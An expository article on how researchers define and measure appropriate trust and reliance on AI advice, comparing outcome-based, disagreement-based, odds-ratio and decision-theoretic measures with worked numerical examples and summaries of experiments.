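In Lee and See's diagram, distrust is trust that is lower than a system's capability warrants. Many philosophers instead treat distrust as a separate attitude. It is possible to neither trust nor distrust someone, and declining to rely on someone isn't necessarily distrust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of not relying on a colleague's help because she is very busy.

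A single scale of trust can hide this difference. Someone who has never heard of the tax program and someone who has caught it inventing deductions might both score close to zero for trust. But the first has no reason to avoid the program and could try it on an old return, while the second has good reason to avoid it.

*Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2025) describes trust and distrust as separate concepts and relates both to appropriate reliance. It notes that researchers have often assumed that explaining an AI system will increase people's trust in it, although experiments have given mixed or inconclusive results. If distrust can be appropriate too, a fall in trust is not always a failure, because an explanation that reveals a serious fault should make people distrust the system.

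Jacovi and colleagues consider distrust warranted if it is caused by the system's inability to keep a contract. They regard warranted distrust as useful because it may be too difficult to build a system that is trustworthy in every respect. Someone who knows that a program transcribes speech well but translates badly can keep using it for transcription. To check whether her distrust of the translations is warranted, researchers could improve the translations and see whether her distrust fades once she has had a chance to notice.

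Distrust can be misplaced as well. *Misplaced trust and distrust*, a paper on medical AI, classifies cases of both errors instead of starting from a definition of good trust. Manzini and colleagues warn that distrust of AI assistants may be concentrated among older people and communities disadvantaged by earlier technologies. If these groups refuse to use assistants that would serve them well, existing inequalities could grow.

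People whom earlier systems treated unfairly may reasonably distrust a new one, because their experience is some evidence that it will do the same. If the new system is fair, they would count as undertrusting under a definition that compares belief with performance. Under a standard based on reasons, their distrust could remain justified until they had better evidence about the new system, which its developer would be best placed to provide.

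## Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

Researchers can't see a person's reasons for trusting a system, but they can record whether she takes its advice. Many therefore study appropriate reliance instead of appropriate trust. Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is incorrect, ideally because one can tell the difference.

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed how experiments measure appropriate reliance. They searched two databases for work published since 2018, got 729 results and kept 22 studies that scored people's reliance from their decisions. They classed ten as taking the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. These counts don't show how common each view is in the field, because they excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement with the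 AI or changes of mind.

### Eight possible cases

Suppose someone has to judge whether a hotel review is genuine or fake. She makes a first decision, sees the AI's advice and then makes a final decision. Each of the three can be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis label them in the table below, which matches an earlier one in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024).

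| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
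| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

None of the views counts a wrong final decision as appropriate reliance or a right one as inappropriate reliance. They differ over which cases are evidence about reliance.

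The traditional view, which includes Yang and colleagues' table, leaves out the first decision. If a woman spots a fake review, sees that the AI agrees and keeps her answer, this counts as appropriate reliance, although she might have given the same answer without the AI. If she and the AI both mistake a fake review for a genuine one, this counts as over-reliance, although the AI may not have changed her answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) similarly criticizes studies that measure reliance by agreement, because agreement doesn't distinguish people who rely on an AI from people who already thought the same.

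When there are more than two possible answers, the table's labels can be wrong. Suppose a participant in the leaf experiment thinks a birch leaf is oak, the classifier predicts hazel, and she sticks with oak. Her first decision, the advice and her final decision are all wrong, so this counts as over-reliance in the table. But she rejected the advice, which is appropriate reliance under the rule that people should reject wrong advice.

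The term "over-reliance" is also used inconsistently. In the dominance view it means switching to the AI's answer, whether or not that helps, so someone who corrects a mistake by switching shows "beneficial over-reliance". Raees and Papangelis also give a formula for over-reliance that counts only people who abandon a right answer for a wrong one. Their table, however, also applies the term when the person and the AI are both wrong throughout. Two studies could therefore report different rates of over-reliance for the same decisions.

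Thirteen of the 22 studies reported over-reliance, but only eight reported under-reliance. If a study measures only over-reliance, a general drop in agreement with the AI can look like an improvement, even if people are also rejecting more correct advice.

### Scoring only the disagreements

The appropriateness view comes from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They wanted to know whether the AI had talked someone into a mistake or she would have made it anyway, a difference they think matters ethically. They therefore ask for a first decision and calculate two scores:

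Relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice / cases with a wrong first decision and correct advice

Relative self-reliance = correct first decisions kept / cases with a correct first decision and wrong advice

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1. Someone who always takes the AI's answer scores 1 for relative AI reliance and 0 for relative self-reliance, while someone who always keeps her first answer scores the reverse. Scoring well on both requires telling good advice from bad. Schemmer and colleagues call the pair of scores the "appropriateness of reliance".

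They tried out the scores in an experiment with hotel reviews. After one exclusion, 199 participants each judged 16 reviews. The AI classified 86% of reviews correctly overall, but the researchers chose these 16 so that it got exactly half right. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw highlighting on the words that most influenced it.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighting |
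|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Participants who saw the highlighting switched to correct advice more often, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance. Both groups were about equally good at resisting wrong advice. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so a study that recorded only final decisions could easily have missed the effect.

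Schemmer and colleagues use the two scores to measure the degree of appropriate reliance, but they define appropriate reliance itself as all or nothing. People achieve it if they perform better with the AI than either they or the AI would alone. On average, the group with highlighting met this definition, scoring 56.3% with the AI's advice, compared with 53.9% on their own and 50% for the AI alone on these reviews. But its members rejected correct advice in 61% of the cases where it would have fixed their mistake. They met the definition partly because the researchers had picked so many reviews that the AI got wrong.

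People also cannot pass the test in some situations where the right strategy is obvious. Schemmer and colleagues cite a 2008 paper by Wang and colleagues, which gives the example of automation that is 99% reliable and a person who is right half the time. Wang and colleagues think she should always rely on the automation. If its errors follow no pattern she could detect, this is her best strategy, but it only lets her match the automation's performance, so she fails the test. Schemmer and colleagues set such cases aside and focus on tasks where people might learn to spot a pattern in at least some of the AI's errors.

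### What agreement can hide

Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the AI agrees with a person's first decision, for two reasons. If the person then keeps her answer, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself. If she changes her answer, the researchers consider this collaboration with the AI rather than reliance on it.

These are good reasons not to count agreement as evidence of reliance, but one drawback of excluding it is that few cases remain. Each participant in the hotel experiment received eight correct and eight incorrect pieces of advice, and first decisions were right a little over half the time, so each of a participant's scores would have been based on only about four cases. A single change of mind could move a score by 25 percentage points. The problem gets worse as people and AI become more accurate, because they agree more often.

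The scores also miss any effect of advice that agrees with a person's initial judgment. A doctor might think a mole is probably harmless but plan to ask a colleague. An AI also calls it harmless, so she sends the patient home. If the mole is cancerous, the AI's advice did harm by stopping her from checking. But her diagnosis never changed, so the case affects neither score. Under the traditional view, the case would at least count as an error, although it would also count as one if she had ignored the AI.

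In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) define an AI's influence to include changes in people's confidence as well as in their decisions. They applied their measures to four medical studies with 330 practitioners and over 15,000 decisions. Practitioners and AI agreed in up to 81% of cases, but the AI's influence on the quality of decisions varied a lot between studies, so a high rate of agreement was a poor guide to how much the AI helped.

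Confirmation can be useful too, for example when it saves a doctor an hour of needless worry. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) argues that studies of trust, reliance and task performance miss other kinds of value that AI can offer clinicians.

### How strongly advice sways people

The dominance view concerns how strongly a system pushes people towards good or bad decisions. According to Casolin and colleagues, Cabitza and colleagues proposed this view in 2023 and measure the system's influence with odds ratios. The odds of an event are the number of cases in which it happens divided by the number in which it doesn't.

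Automation bias = odds of giving up a correct decision for wrong advice / odds of keeping a correct decision against wrong advice

A value above 1 means that the AI misleads people more often than they resist it. A second ratio, detrimental algorithmic aversion, divides the odds of keeping a wrong decision despite correct advice by the odds of correcting it. A value below 1 means that people usually accept the AI's corrections.

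Suppose that in 100 cases someone gives in to wrong advice 4 times and resists it 12 times. The odds are 4/96 and 12/88, and her automation bias is the first divided by the second, about 0.31. With the same 4 and 12 in only 20 cases, it would be about 0.17. In the extra 80 cases, she and the AI might simply have agreed from the start. Agreement therefore affects this score even though it doesn't show how she handles wrong advice. Her relative self-reliance would be 12/16 either way.

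The two newer views have led to different findings about explanations. Schemmer and colleagues found that highlighting helped people accept correct advice. Cabitza and colleagues applied their ratios to four of their own earlier studies and found that explanations made people more likely to follow wrong advice. In an experiment with 274 participants, Casolin and colleagues found no benefit from explanations on any form of reliance. Explanations with examples seemed to make the AI easier to understand but were associated with more reliance on its mistakes.

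Raees and Papangelis found similarly mixed results across their 22 studies. They classify the effects of attempts to improve reliance as positive in seven, negative in five and absent in six. The tasks ranged from maze puzzles to medical diagnosis, and 20 studies used lay people or online workers, so the tasks and participants may explain the differences in results as much as the definitions do.

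### Too much reliance, or reliance in the wrong cases?

Some definitions concern how often people rely on a system rather than what happens in each case. In *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023), people could type the distorted characters in a picture themselves or hand the task over to an AI, and they chose before seeing the AI's answer. Fukuchi and Yamada wanted the probability that a person would hand over a picture to be close to the AI's probability of reading it correctly.

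This can be a poor target when the AI's chance is near the middle, just as following the leaf classifier at random 74% of the time was worse than always following it. The problem mattered little in this experiment because the AI's chances were mostly near 0% or 100%, where it is also sensible to hand over almost never or almost always.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), separates how often a person relies on an AI from how well she chooses when to rely on it. They argue that the usual case-by-case definition mixes the two and can lead to contradictory diagnoses. Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. A user accepts 74 of its correct answers and 17 of its wrong ones, so she gets 77 right. Most of her errors come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that she relies on the AI too much. But she would have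 got 80 right by accepting every answer.

Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which she goes with the AI:

γ = Pr(final decision = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer)

Some researchers compare a person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case, the same advice and the person's own answer, and who knows how likely each answer is to be right. This decision-maker's score is the rational benchmark. The rational baseline is the score from always using the person's answer or always using the AI's, whichever is better on average.

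Suppose a person and an AI disagree about 100 photographs, and exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right on 90% of the 60 sharp photographs but only 20% of the 40 blurred ones. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on the sharp photographs and the person on the blurred ones. A real user follows the AI on 50 of the sharp photographs and 20 of the blurred ones. The table shows how many answers each strategy would get right on average.

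| Strategy | Follows the AI | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI (baseline) | 100 times | 62 |
| Ideal decision-maker (benchmark) | 60 times | 86 |
| Best choice of 70 cases | 70 times | 80 |
| Real user | 70 times | 66 |

The user falls 20 answers short of the benchmark. She follows the AI 70 times instead of 60, and she would lose 6 answers this way even if she chose perfectly when to follow it. Guo and colleagues call this reliance loss. She loses the other 14, which they call discrimination loss, because she follows the AI on some blurred photographs and overrules it on some sharp ones. They divide each loss by the gap between benchmark and baseline, here 24 answers, which gives a reliance loss of 25% and a discrimination loss of 58%. Warning her to trust the AI less would not address the discrimination loss, which is the larger problem, but it might help to tell her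 that the AI struggles with blurred photographs.

Measuring the loss in correct answers, money or points also shows how much a mistake matters. If the person and the AI were equally likely to be right in every case, any level of reliance would do equally well, so a level that looked too high would not be a problem.

Guo and colleagues applied this method to three published experiments. In a 2021 experiment, Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people answer questions from a law-school entrance test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did rely on it more than the ideal decision-maker would have, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting advice in the wrong cases.

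Another of the experiments, by Lai and Tan, used hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker, choosing between their answers and the AI's, could hardly have improved on the AI alone. Participants who were told the AI's accuracy had about the same reliance loss as those who saw a heatmap explaining its prediction, but less discrimination loss.

In Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment, adding explanations raised the share of correct final decisions by 2.1 percentage points when participants saw only the AI's overall verdict, and by 3.8 points when they saw its separate verdicts. But any effect on how often participants agreed with the AI was much the same whether it was right or wrong, so the gain is not evidence that they became better at telling good advice from bad.

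Any method that asks people to decide before they see the AI's advice may change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. In the third experiment that Guo and colleagues examined, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some made their own prediction before seeing the AI's, and others saw the case and the AI's prediction together. Those who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected decisions in two or more steps.

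Guo and colleagues also assume that people choose between their own answer and the AI's. When the answer is a number, people often settle somewhere in between. Researchers then use the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves from her first estimate divided by the distance between that estimate and the advice. If her first estimate is 100, the AI's is 200 and her final one is 130, the weight is 0.3. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) adapts Schemmer and colleagues' scores to numerical estimates by counting a change as reliance when its weight is above a cut-off, and reports results for cut-offs of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99. The weight of 0.3 in the example counts as reliance only at the lowest cut-off.

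### Good bets that turn out badly

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) criticise what they call outcome-graded reliance, which judges people by whether the AI's advice turned out to be correct. In their example, someone who is right 60% of the time follows an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, and the AI happens to be wrong. By the outcome-graded standard, she relied on the AI inappropriately, although she had good reason to follow it.

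Their other example involves two identical loan applications. The AI recommends approving both, and the loan officer agrees. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Under the outcome-graded definition, the officer relied on the AI appropriately for the loan that was repaid and inappropriately for the one that defaulted, even though she had no way to tell the two applications apart.

Fok and Weld instead propose strategy-graded reliance, under which accepting advice is appropriate when the AI is expected to do better than the person, and rejecting it is appropriate otherwise. By this standard, both of the loan officer's decisions get the same verdict, and a patient's choice of the best doctor in the world is appropriate even if the treatment fails.

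What people should expect from an AI's advice depends on the information they use. If they know only how well they and the AI have performed in the past, they can only choose a general policy, such as always following the AI, and no general policy can beat the better of the two. Details of the case can help them do better. For example, an experienced photographer knows that automatic exposure usually works but overrides it in snow. The advice itself may also help, since someone who knows that an AI rarely raises a false alarm can accept its alarms and check only its all-clears. Fok and Weld think explanations seldom help much further unless they let people verify the answer, as a path drawn through a maze does.

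They leave some doubt about whose expectation counts. They accept that someone could follow a strategy-graded policy and still perform badly because she misjudged her own accuracy and the AI's. A man who greatly overrates himself and ignores a much better AI relies appropriately if his own estimates set the standard, but not if the true probabilities do. The second standard, however, may demand knowledge that he had no way of getting.

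Guo and colleagues also want to judge strategies, so they use the true probabilities. These are hard to estimate when every case is different. In their main analyses, they treat the recorded outcomes as if the ideal decision-maker could have predicted them, which gives her almost perfect hindsight. This sets the benchmark too high and brings back part of the problem with judging by outcomes. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analyses with similar cases grouped together, which tends to set the benchmark too low.

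Researchers also disagree about whether it is appropriate to follow an accurate AI every time. Raees and Papangelis say that this may improve performance but is not appropriate, because such users are "merely complying with the system". Wang and colleagues would call it appropriate if the AI was far better than the person and she could not spot its errors. On Schemmer and colleagues' measures, she would score 1 for relative AI reliance and 0 for relative self-reliance. The 0 accurately describes her behaviour, but it would be unfair to treat it as a fault when any attempt to raise it would lose her more correct answers than it gained.

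Outcomes are still useful for comparing groups. If two groups see the same cases and the same advice, luck affects both about equally. Over hundreds of decisions, the group that more often accepts correct advice and rejects wrong advice is probably better at telling good advice from bad. Judging a single loan or diagnosis by its outcome is much harder to defend.

People can get a perfect outcome-graded score and still make poor decisions. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Its explanations let them recognise exactly when it is right, so they accept those answers and classify the other images themselves. Avery is right 80% of the time alone and Blake 50%, so with the AI they reach 82% and 55%. Both rely on it almost perfectly, but Blake still gets nearly half the images wrong. Fok and Weld suggest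 that researchers should either judge reliance by strategy or drop the term "appropriate reliance" and measure how well people and AI perform together.

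## Three users judged by each definition

Whether a user trusts a system appropriately can depend on which of the definitions so far is applied. The following example, with invented people and numbers, shows this.

Three users look at the same 100 photographs of roofs and say whether each one shows storm damage, yes or no. An AI advises them and is right about 80 of the photographs. Each user would be right about 70 alone, and knows it. The cases divide in the same way for all three:

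| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User right | 60 | 10 |
| User wrong | 20 | 10 |

The users keep their answers whenever the AI agrees with them, so they differ only in what they believe about the AI and in how they handle the 30 disagreements.

- **User A** thinks the AI is 80% accurate. She switches to its answer in half the disagreements of each kind, 10 of the 20 in which it is right and 5 of the 10 in which it is wrong.
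- **User B** thinks the AI is 95% accurate and always switches.
- **User C** thinks the AI is only 60% accurate. But she switches in 16 of the 20 cases in which it is right and in only 2 of the 10 in which it is wrong, perhaps because she has noticed that it mistakes shadows for damage.

The table scores them by the main definitions.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 75 | 80 | 84 |
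| Perceived minus actual accuracy (points) | 0 | +15 | −20 |
| Overtrust cases (followed wrong advice) | 15 | 20 | 12 |
| Undertrust cases (rejected correct advice) | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Wrong about whether she or the AI is better? | No | No | Yes, undertrust |
| Does better than both the AI and the user alone? | No | No | Yes |

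User A, for example, gets the 60 shared correct answers, 10 more by switching to the AI's answer and 5 by keeping her own. Her overtrust cases are the 5 times she switched to a wrong answer and the 10 photographs that she and the AI both got wrong. Every user has those 10, because none of them questions the AI when it agrees with them. The appropriateness view in Raees and Papangelis' comparison leaves these 10 cases out, which would cut the three users' overtrust counts to 5, 10 and 2.

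### The best estimate and the worst decisions

If appropriate trust is a match between perceived and actual performance, only A has it, and she makes the worst decisions of the three. C judges the AI's performance least accurately but makes the best decisions. The sentence in Yang and colleagues' paper therefore ranks A first and C last, while the table, which counts good decisions, reverses that order.

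The last two rows of the scores are opposites. A and B pass Okamura and Yamada's test because they rightly think the AI is better than they are, and C fails because she thinks it is worse. Only C passes Schemmer and colleagues' test. B fails it because a score of 80 only ties with the AI.

A did poorly because she didn't act on her belief, which would have served her well. In a yes-or-no task, the gap between the AI's score and the user's is the number of disagreements in which the AI is right minus the number in which it is wrong. Here the gap is 10 and there are 30 disagreements, so the AI is right in 20 and wrong in 10. Someone who knows this but can't tell which 20 those are should switch to the AI's answer every time, but A switches only some of the time.

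Psychologists call a similar habit probability matching. *Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception* gives the example of a light that is green 70% of the time. People guess green on about 70% of trials instead of every time, which lowers their score, just as following the leaf classifier at random would have. If A matched the AI's record by switching to its answer in two thirds of the disagreements, she would average about 77 correct answers, still fewer than B.

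B's belief is wrong, but the error is harmless here. If the AI were 95% accurate, it would be right in 27.5 of the 30 disagreements on average, not 20. Any estimate above B's own accuracy of 70% would still justify always switching, and B can do no better without some way to tell the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones.

C has such a way, and it doesn't depend on her estimate of the AI's overall accuracy. That estimate is an average over 100 photographs, while each decision is about one of them. A user who knows nothing else about a photograph can use the average to choose between her answer and the AI's. When she does know something else, the average isn't enough to decide, and judging shadows well may help her more than an accurate estimate. The definitions conflict because they concern different abilities: how well a user estimates the AI's accuracy, whether she knows if she or the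 AI is generally better, and how well she chooses between two answers to the same question. A is best at the first and C at the last.

This affects what would help each user. Guo and colleagues suggest telling people the AI's accuracy if they misjudge it. People who judge it correctly but still choose badly may need stronger incentives, a clearer display or a prompt to stop and think. A already knows the accuracy, so telling her would do nothing. Telling B would correct a belief but change no decisions. Telling C could do harm. If she decided always to defer to a system more accurate than herself, she would drop from 84 correct answers to 80.

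Real experiments have had similar results. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites earlier research in which showing people a model's confidence helped them calibrate their trust but did not by itself improve the decisions they made with it. A 2022 study found that people could decide more accurately when a model appeared more confident than it should have been. In the invented example, an AI that exaggerated its accuracy might make A more like B, so that her estimate would no longer be perfect but she would get five more answers right.

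### When one kind of mistake costs more

Counting correct answers treats all mistakes as equally bad. An insurer might think it worse to follow the AI into a mistake than to ignore it when it was right, for example because customers are angrier about errors they can blame on a machine. Suppose that following wrong advice costs *k* times as much as rejecting correct advice. The users' total costs are then:

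- A: 15*k* + 10
- B: 20*k*
- C: 12*k* + 4

A does better than B when 15*k* + 10 is less than 20*k*, which means when *k* is greater than 2. The threshold is 2 because the AI is right in two disagreements for every one in which it is wrong, so when *k* is 2, one bad switch cancels out two good ones. The table also includes a user who never switches and so makes 10 mistakes by following wrong advice and 20 by rejecting correct advice.

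| *k* | A | B | C | Never switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 13.75 | 5 | 7 | 22.5 |
| 1 | 25 | 20 | 16 | 30 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 28 | 40 |
| 3 | 55 | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| 9 | 145 | 180 | 112 | 110 |

So C is not always best. B does better when *k* is below 0.5, because C's four rejections of correct advice then do more harm than B's eight extra bad switches. When *k* is above 8, even C's two bad switches do so much harm that refusing every switch would be better. A is not best at any value of *k*, although her estimate of the AI's accuracy is exactly right. She does better than B only at values of *k* where never switching would be better than either.

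These comparisons assume that the users do not change their behaviour as *k* rises. A sensible C would become more selective, switching only when she was nearly sure. Still, *k* would affect how A and B rank on the quality of their decisions but not on the accuracy of their beliefs.

### Too much reliance or too little?

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple test of whether someone relies on an AI too much. A person over-relies if the share of the AI's recommendations they go along with is higher than the share that are correct. The AI is right in 80 cases. A's final answers match the AI's in 85 cases, B's in 100 and C's in 88, so all three over-rely by this test, including C, who has the lowest opinion of the AI.

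Schoeffer and colleagues do not treat this number as a measure of decision quality. They show that someone who follows a 70%-accurate AI exactly 70% of the time may get anything from 40% to 100% of decisions right, depending on which recommendations she follows. By their formulas, someone who follows the three users' AI as often as A does could score between 65 and 95, and A's 75 is a third of the way up that range. The range for C is 68 to 92, and her 84 is two thirds of the way up.

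Guo and colleagues' reliance level, which counts only the disagreements, is 50% for A, 100% for B and 60% for C. Whether these levels are too high or too low depends on what the ideal decision-maker is assumed to know, and the example allows at least three different assumptions.

| What the ideal decision-maker knows | Disagreements in which she follows the AI | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Only how accurate the AI and the user are | 30 | 80 |
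| Also whatever clue C is using | 18 | 84 |
| Which answer is right every time | 20 | 90 |

If nobody could see a pattern in the AI's errors, B would be the ideal user, and A and C would both under-rely. If C's clue is the only information available, C is the ideal user. She accepts 18 answers, of which 16 are right, and refuses 12, of which 8 are wrong, so she couldn't make better choices with the same clue. With perfect hindsight, none of the three is ideal, because B over-relies and A and C under-rely.

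Even the division of losses needs careful reading. Measured against perfect hindsight, A loses 5 correct answers by following the AI too seldom and 10 by following it in the wrong cases. C loses 2 and 4 in the same ways. B loses 10 by following the AI too often and none by choosing the wrong cases, but only because he always switches to the AI's answer and so never has to choose. He shows no sign of being able to tell the cases apart.

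The middle row seems the fairest standard for these three users, since at least one of them, C, was able to find the clue. It may still be unfair to A and B if C learned about shadows from years of inspecting roofs. The same doubt applies to Fok and Weld's strategy-graded reliance.

### What the scores leave out

Trust is warranted if the AI's trustworthiness caused it. The example so far doesn't show whether this is true for any of the three users. We would need to know where their estimates came from and whether those estimates would change if the AI changed.

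A may have checked the AI's answers on earlier jobs and found that four in five were right, or she may have picked a round number that happened to be correct. Her score is the same either way, but her trust is warranted only if she checked. B may have tested the AI on sharp photographs taken in good light, where it is right 95% of the time. A worse AI would have done worse on that test, so his trust could be warranted even though it is too high for the photographs he is looking at now. C's 60% may reflect the AI's record on difficult roofs, or a dislike of computers that would remain however much the AI improved.

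Researchers could test these general estimates by changing the AI's accuracy and asking the users again. That would not test C's skill at picking out good answers, which may have a different source.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* makes an argument that closely fits C. Jacovi and colleagues imagine two models that are each right half the time on a yes-or-no task. One guesses at random. The other is right more often about some kinds of case than about others, and an explanation reveals which. People can reasonably trust some of the second model's answers more, although it is no more accurate overall. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in a model's correctness depends on whether the user has access to the patterns that separate its correct answers from its mistakes, and is not really trust in its general performance.

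By that account, C's trust may be more appropriate than A's. One could test this by changing the AI so that it no longer makes errors about shadows but makes equally many new ones about moss. Its accuracy would stay at 80%, so A would have no reason to revise her estimate. If C accepts individual answers according to how trustworthy they are, she should learn, given time, to accept the AI's answers about shadows and doubt those about moss. If she kept rejecting the same kinds of answer as before, her earlier success would seem more likely to have come from a habit that happened to suit the old model.

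### Does C mean what she says?

A defender of the matching definition could reply that C's stated belief is not her real trust. She says the AI is less accurate than she is, yet she follows it in 18 of 30 disagreements. If the AI were right in 60 cases and she in 70, it would be right in only 10 of those disagreements. If reliance reveals trust, as Okamura and Yamada assume, C's trust matches the AI's accuracy well enough, and her stated 60% does not measure that trust.

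Her words and her actions are hard to reconcile, but not impossible. To expect only 10 wins for the AI while accepting its answer 18 times, she would have to think each of those 18 answers only slightly more likely than not to be right, averaging no more than 56%. She would also have to be more than 90% sure, on average, of the 12 answers of her own that she keeps. More likely, she has never checked whether the two are consistent. People can form a general opinion of an adviser and judge a particular piece of advice without comparing them. It is also hard to get anyone to express a belief as a percentage.

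There is good evidence that people's stated opinions of an assistant can differ from how much they rely on it. In an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant's reliability at an average of 2.5 out of 7 but followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. Ratings and reliance mostly agreed in these experiments, and where they didn't, the ratings were usually more sensitive to the adviser's quality, so the gap doesn't make behaviour a better measure of what participants thought.

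Reliance can also reflect convenience. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained of made-up facts and bad mathematics but still used AI heavily, because it was available at two in the morning and they weren't afraid of looking stupid when they asked it questions. They trusted human experts more but avoided asking them for fear of embarrassment. Convenience could explain why someone with C's opinion of the AI switches often, but she must also be judging the answers themselves, because she switches in 80% of the cases in which the AI is right and only 20% of those in which it is wrong.

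The reply is right that C's choices reveal her trust in particular answers, which her 60% leaves out. But a defender who counts this as her real trust is no longer comparing one overall belief with one overall accuracy, which is what the matching definition was usually taken to mean.

The same reasoning would have to apply to A. Her even split between the AI's answers and her own suggests that she "really" thinks them equally good. If so, her trust was never a perfect match. Yet people who match probabilities have evidently learned how often the green light comes on, since their guesses follow its frequency, and they still don't make the best use of what they know. If researchers infer A's belief from her choices, they can no longer describe her as knowing how accurate the AI is but using that knowledge badly.

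## What counts as actual performance

Every comparison in the roof example used the same figure for the AI's performance, 80 correct answers out of 100 photographs. Real systems seldom have a single agreed figure, and the same user's trust in the same system can count as overtrust under one figure and undertrust under another.

### One test, several figures

Suppose a screening test catches 90% of the people who have a disease and clears 80% of those who don't. One clinic uses it on 1,000 patients with symptoms, of whom 100 are ill. Another uses it on 1,000 people without symptoms, of whom 10 are ill.

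| | 10% are ill | 1% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people caught (recall) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Healthy people cleared | 720 of 900 (80%) | 792 of 990 (80%) |
| All results that are right (accuracy) | 810 of 1,000 (81%) | 801 of 1,000 (80%) |
| Positive results that are right (precision) | 90 of 270 (33%) | 9 of 207 (4%) |
| Negative results that are right | 720 of 730 (99%) | 792 of 793 (99.9%) |

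The test is about 80% accurate in both clinics, but a positive result is correct one time in three at one clinic and about one time in 23 at the other. Parasuraman and Riley described operators who learned to ignore alarms because, as with these positive results, most were false.

A doctor who believes the test is 80% accurate has matched her trust to its accuracy. But if she puts 80% trust in each result, she trusts a positive result too much, by 47 percentage points in the first clinic and 76 in the second, and a negative result too little, by about 20 points in both. A worthless test can even be more accurate than this one. A program that declared everyone healthy would be 99% accurate in the second clinic, though it would never find anyone who was ill.

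The figure that matters depends on who is asking. A patient with a positive result wants to know how likely she is to be ill, which is the precision. A manager deciding whether to offer screening needs to know how many ill people the test would catch and how many healthy people it would wrongly flag. Zahedi and colleagues' definition, which compares the probability a person assigns with the actual probability, works for either question once the contract is specified. The contract has to cover both what the test should do and who is taking it. If the first clinic began inviting people without symptoms, a doctor's trust in its positive results could suddenly become far too high, even though the test had not changed.

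### Which figure do people's ratings match?

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, looked for a performance figure that people's ratings would match without instruction. They recruited 418 people in the UK, not chosen for medical expertise, and showed each of them 15 pictures of skin lesions. Each picture came with a program's melanoma score, a reliability score for how closely the picture resembled the program's training data, and a map of the pixels that had influenced the result. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was. They also completed a 30-item questionnaire about trust in the system.

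The researchers had prepared five sets of 15 pictures, so participants saw the program do better or worse depending on their set. For each set they calculated accuracy, precision, recall and F1, a combination of precision and recall that is high only when both are high. (The screening test would have an F1 of 49% in the first clinic and 8% in the second.) They compared participants' ratings with these figures and with the program's overall performance.

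Which measure of performance matched people's trust depended on how the researchers measured trust. Ratings of individual predictions averaged 70. In all five groups, which had received different introductions to the program, these ratings did not differ significantly from the program's accuracy on the pictures people had seen. Questionnaire scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, averaged 0.73. They came closest to recall, matching it in four of the five groups, and matched accuracy in only one.

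Ventura and colleagues suspect, with good reason, that these matches are coincidences. Only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so participants could not count the program's mistakes. Finding no significant difference between two numbers is also weak evidence that people were aiming for one of them. If participants did aim for a figure, it was probably accuracy, because the 10% who estimated it best earned a £1.50 bonus.

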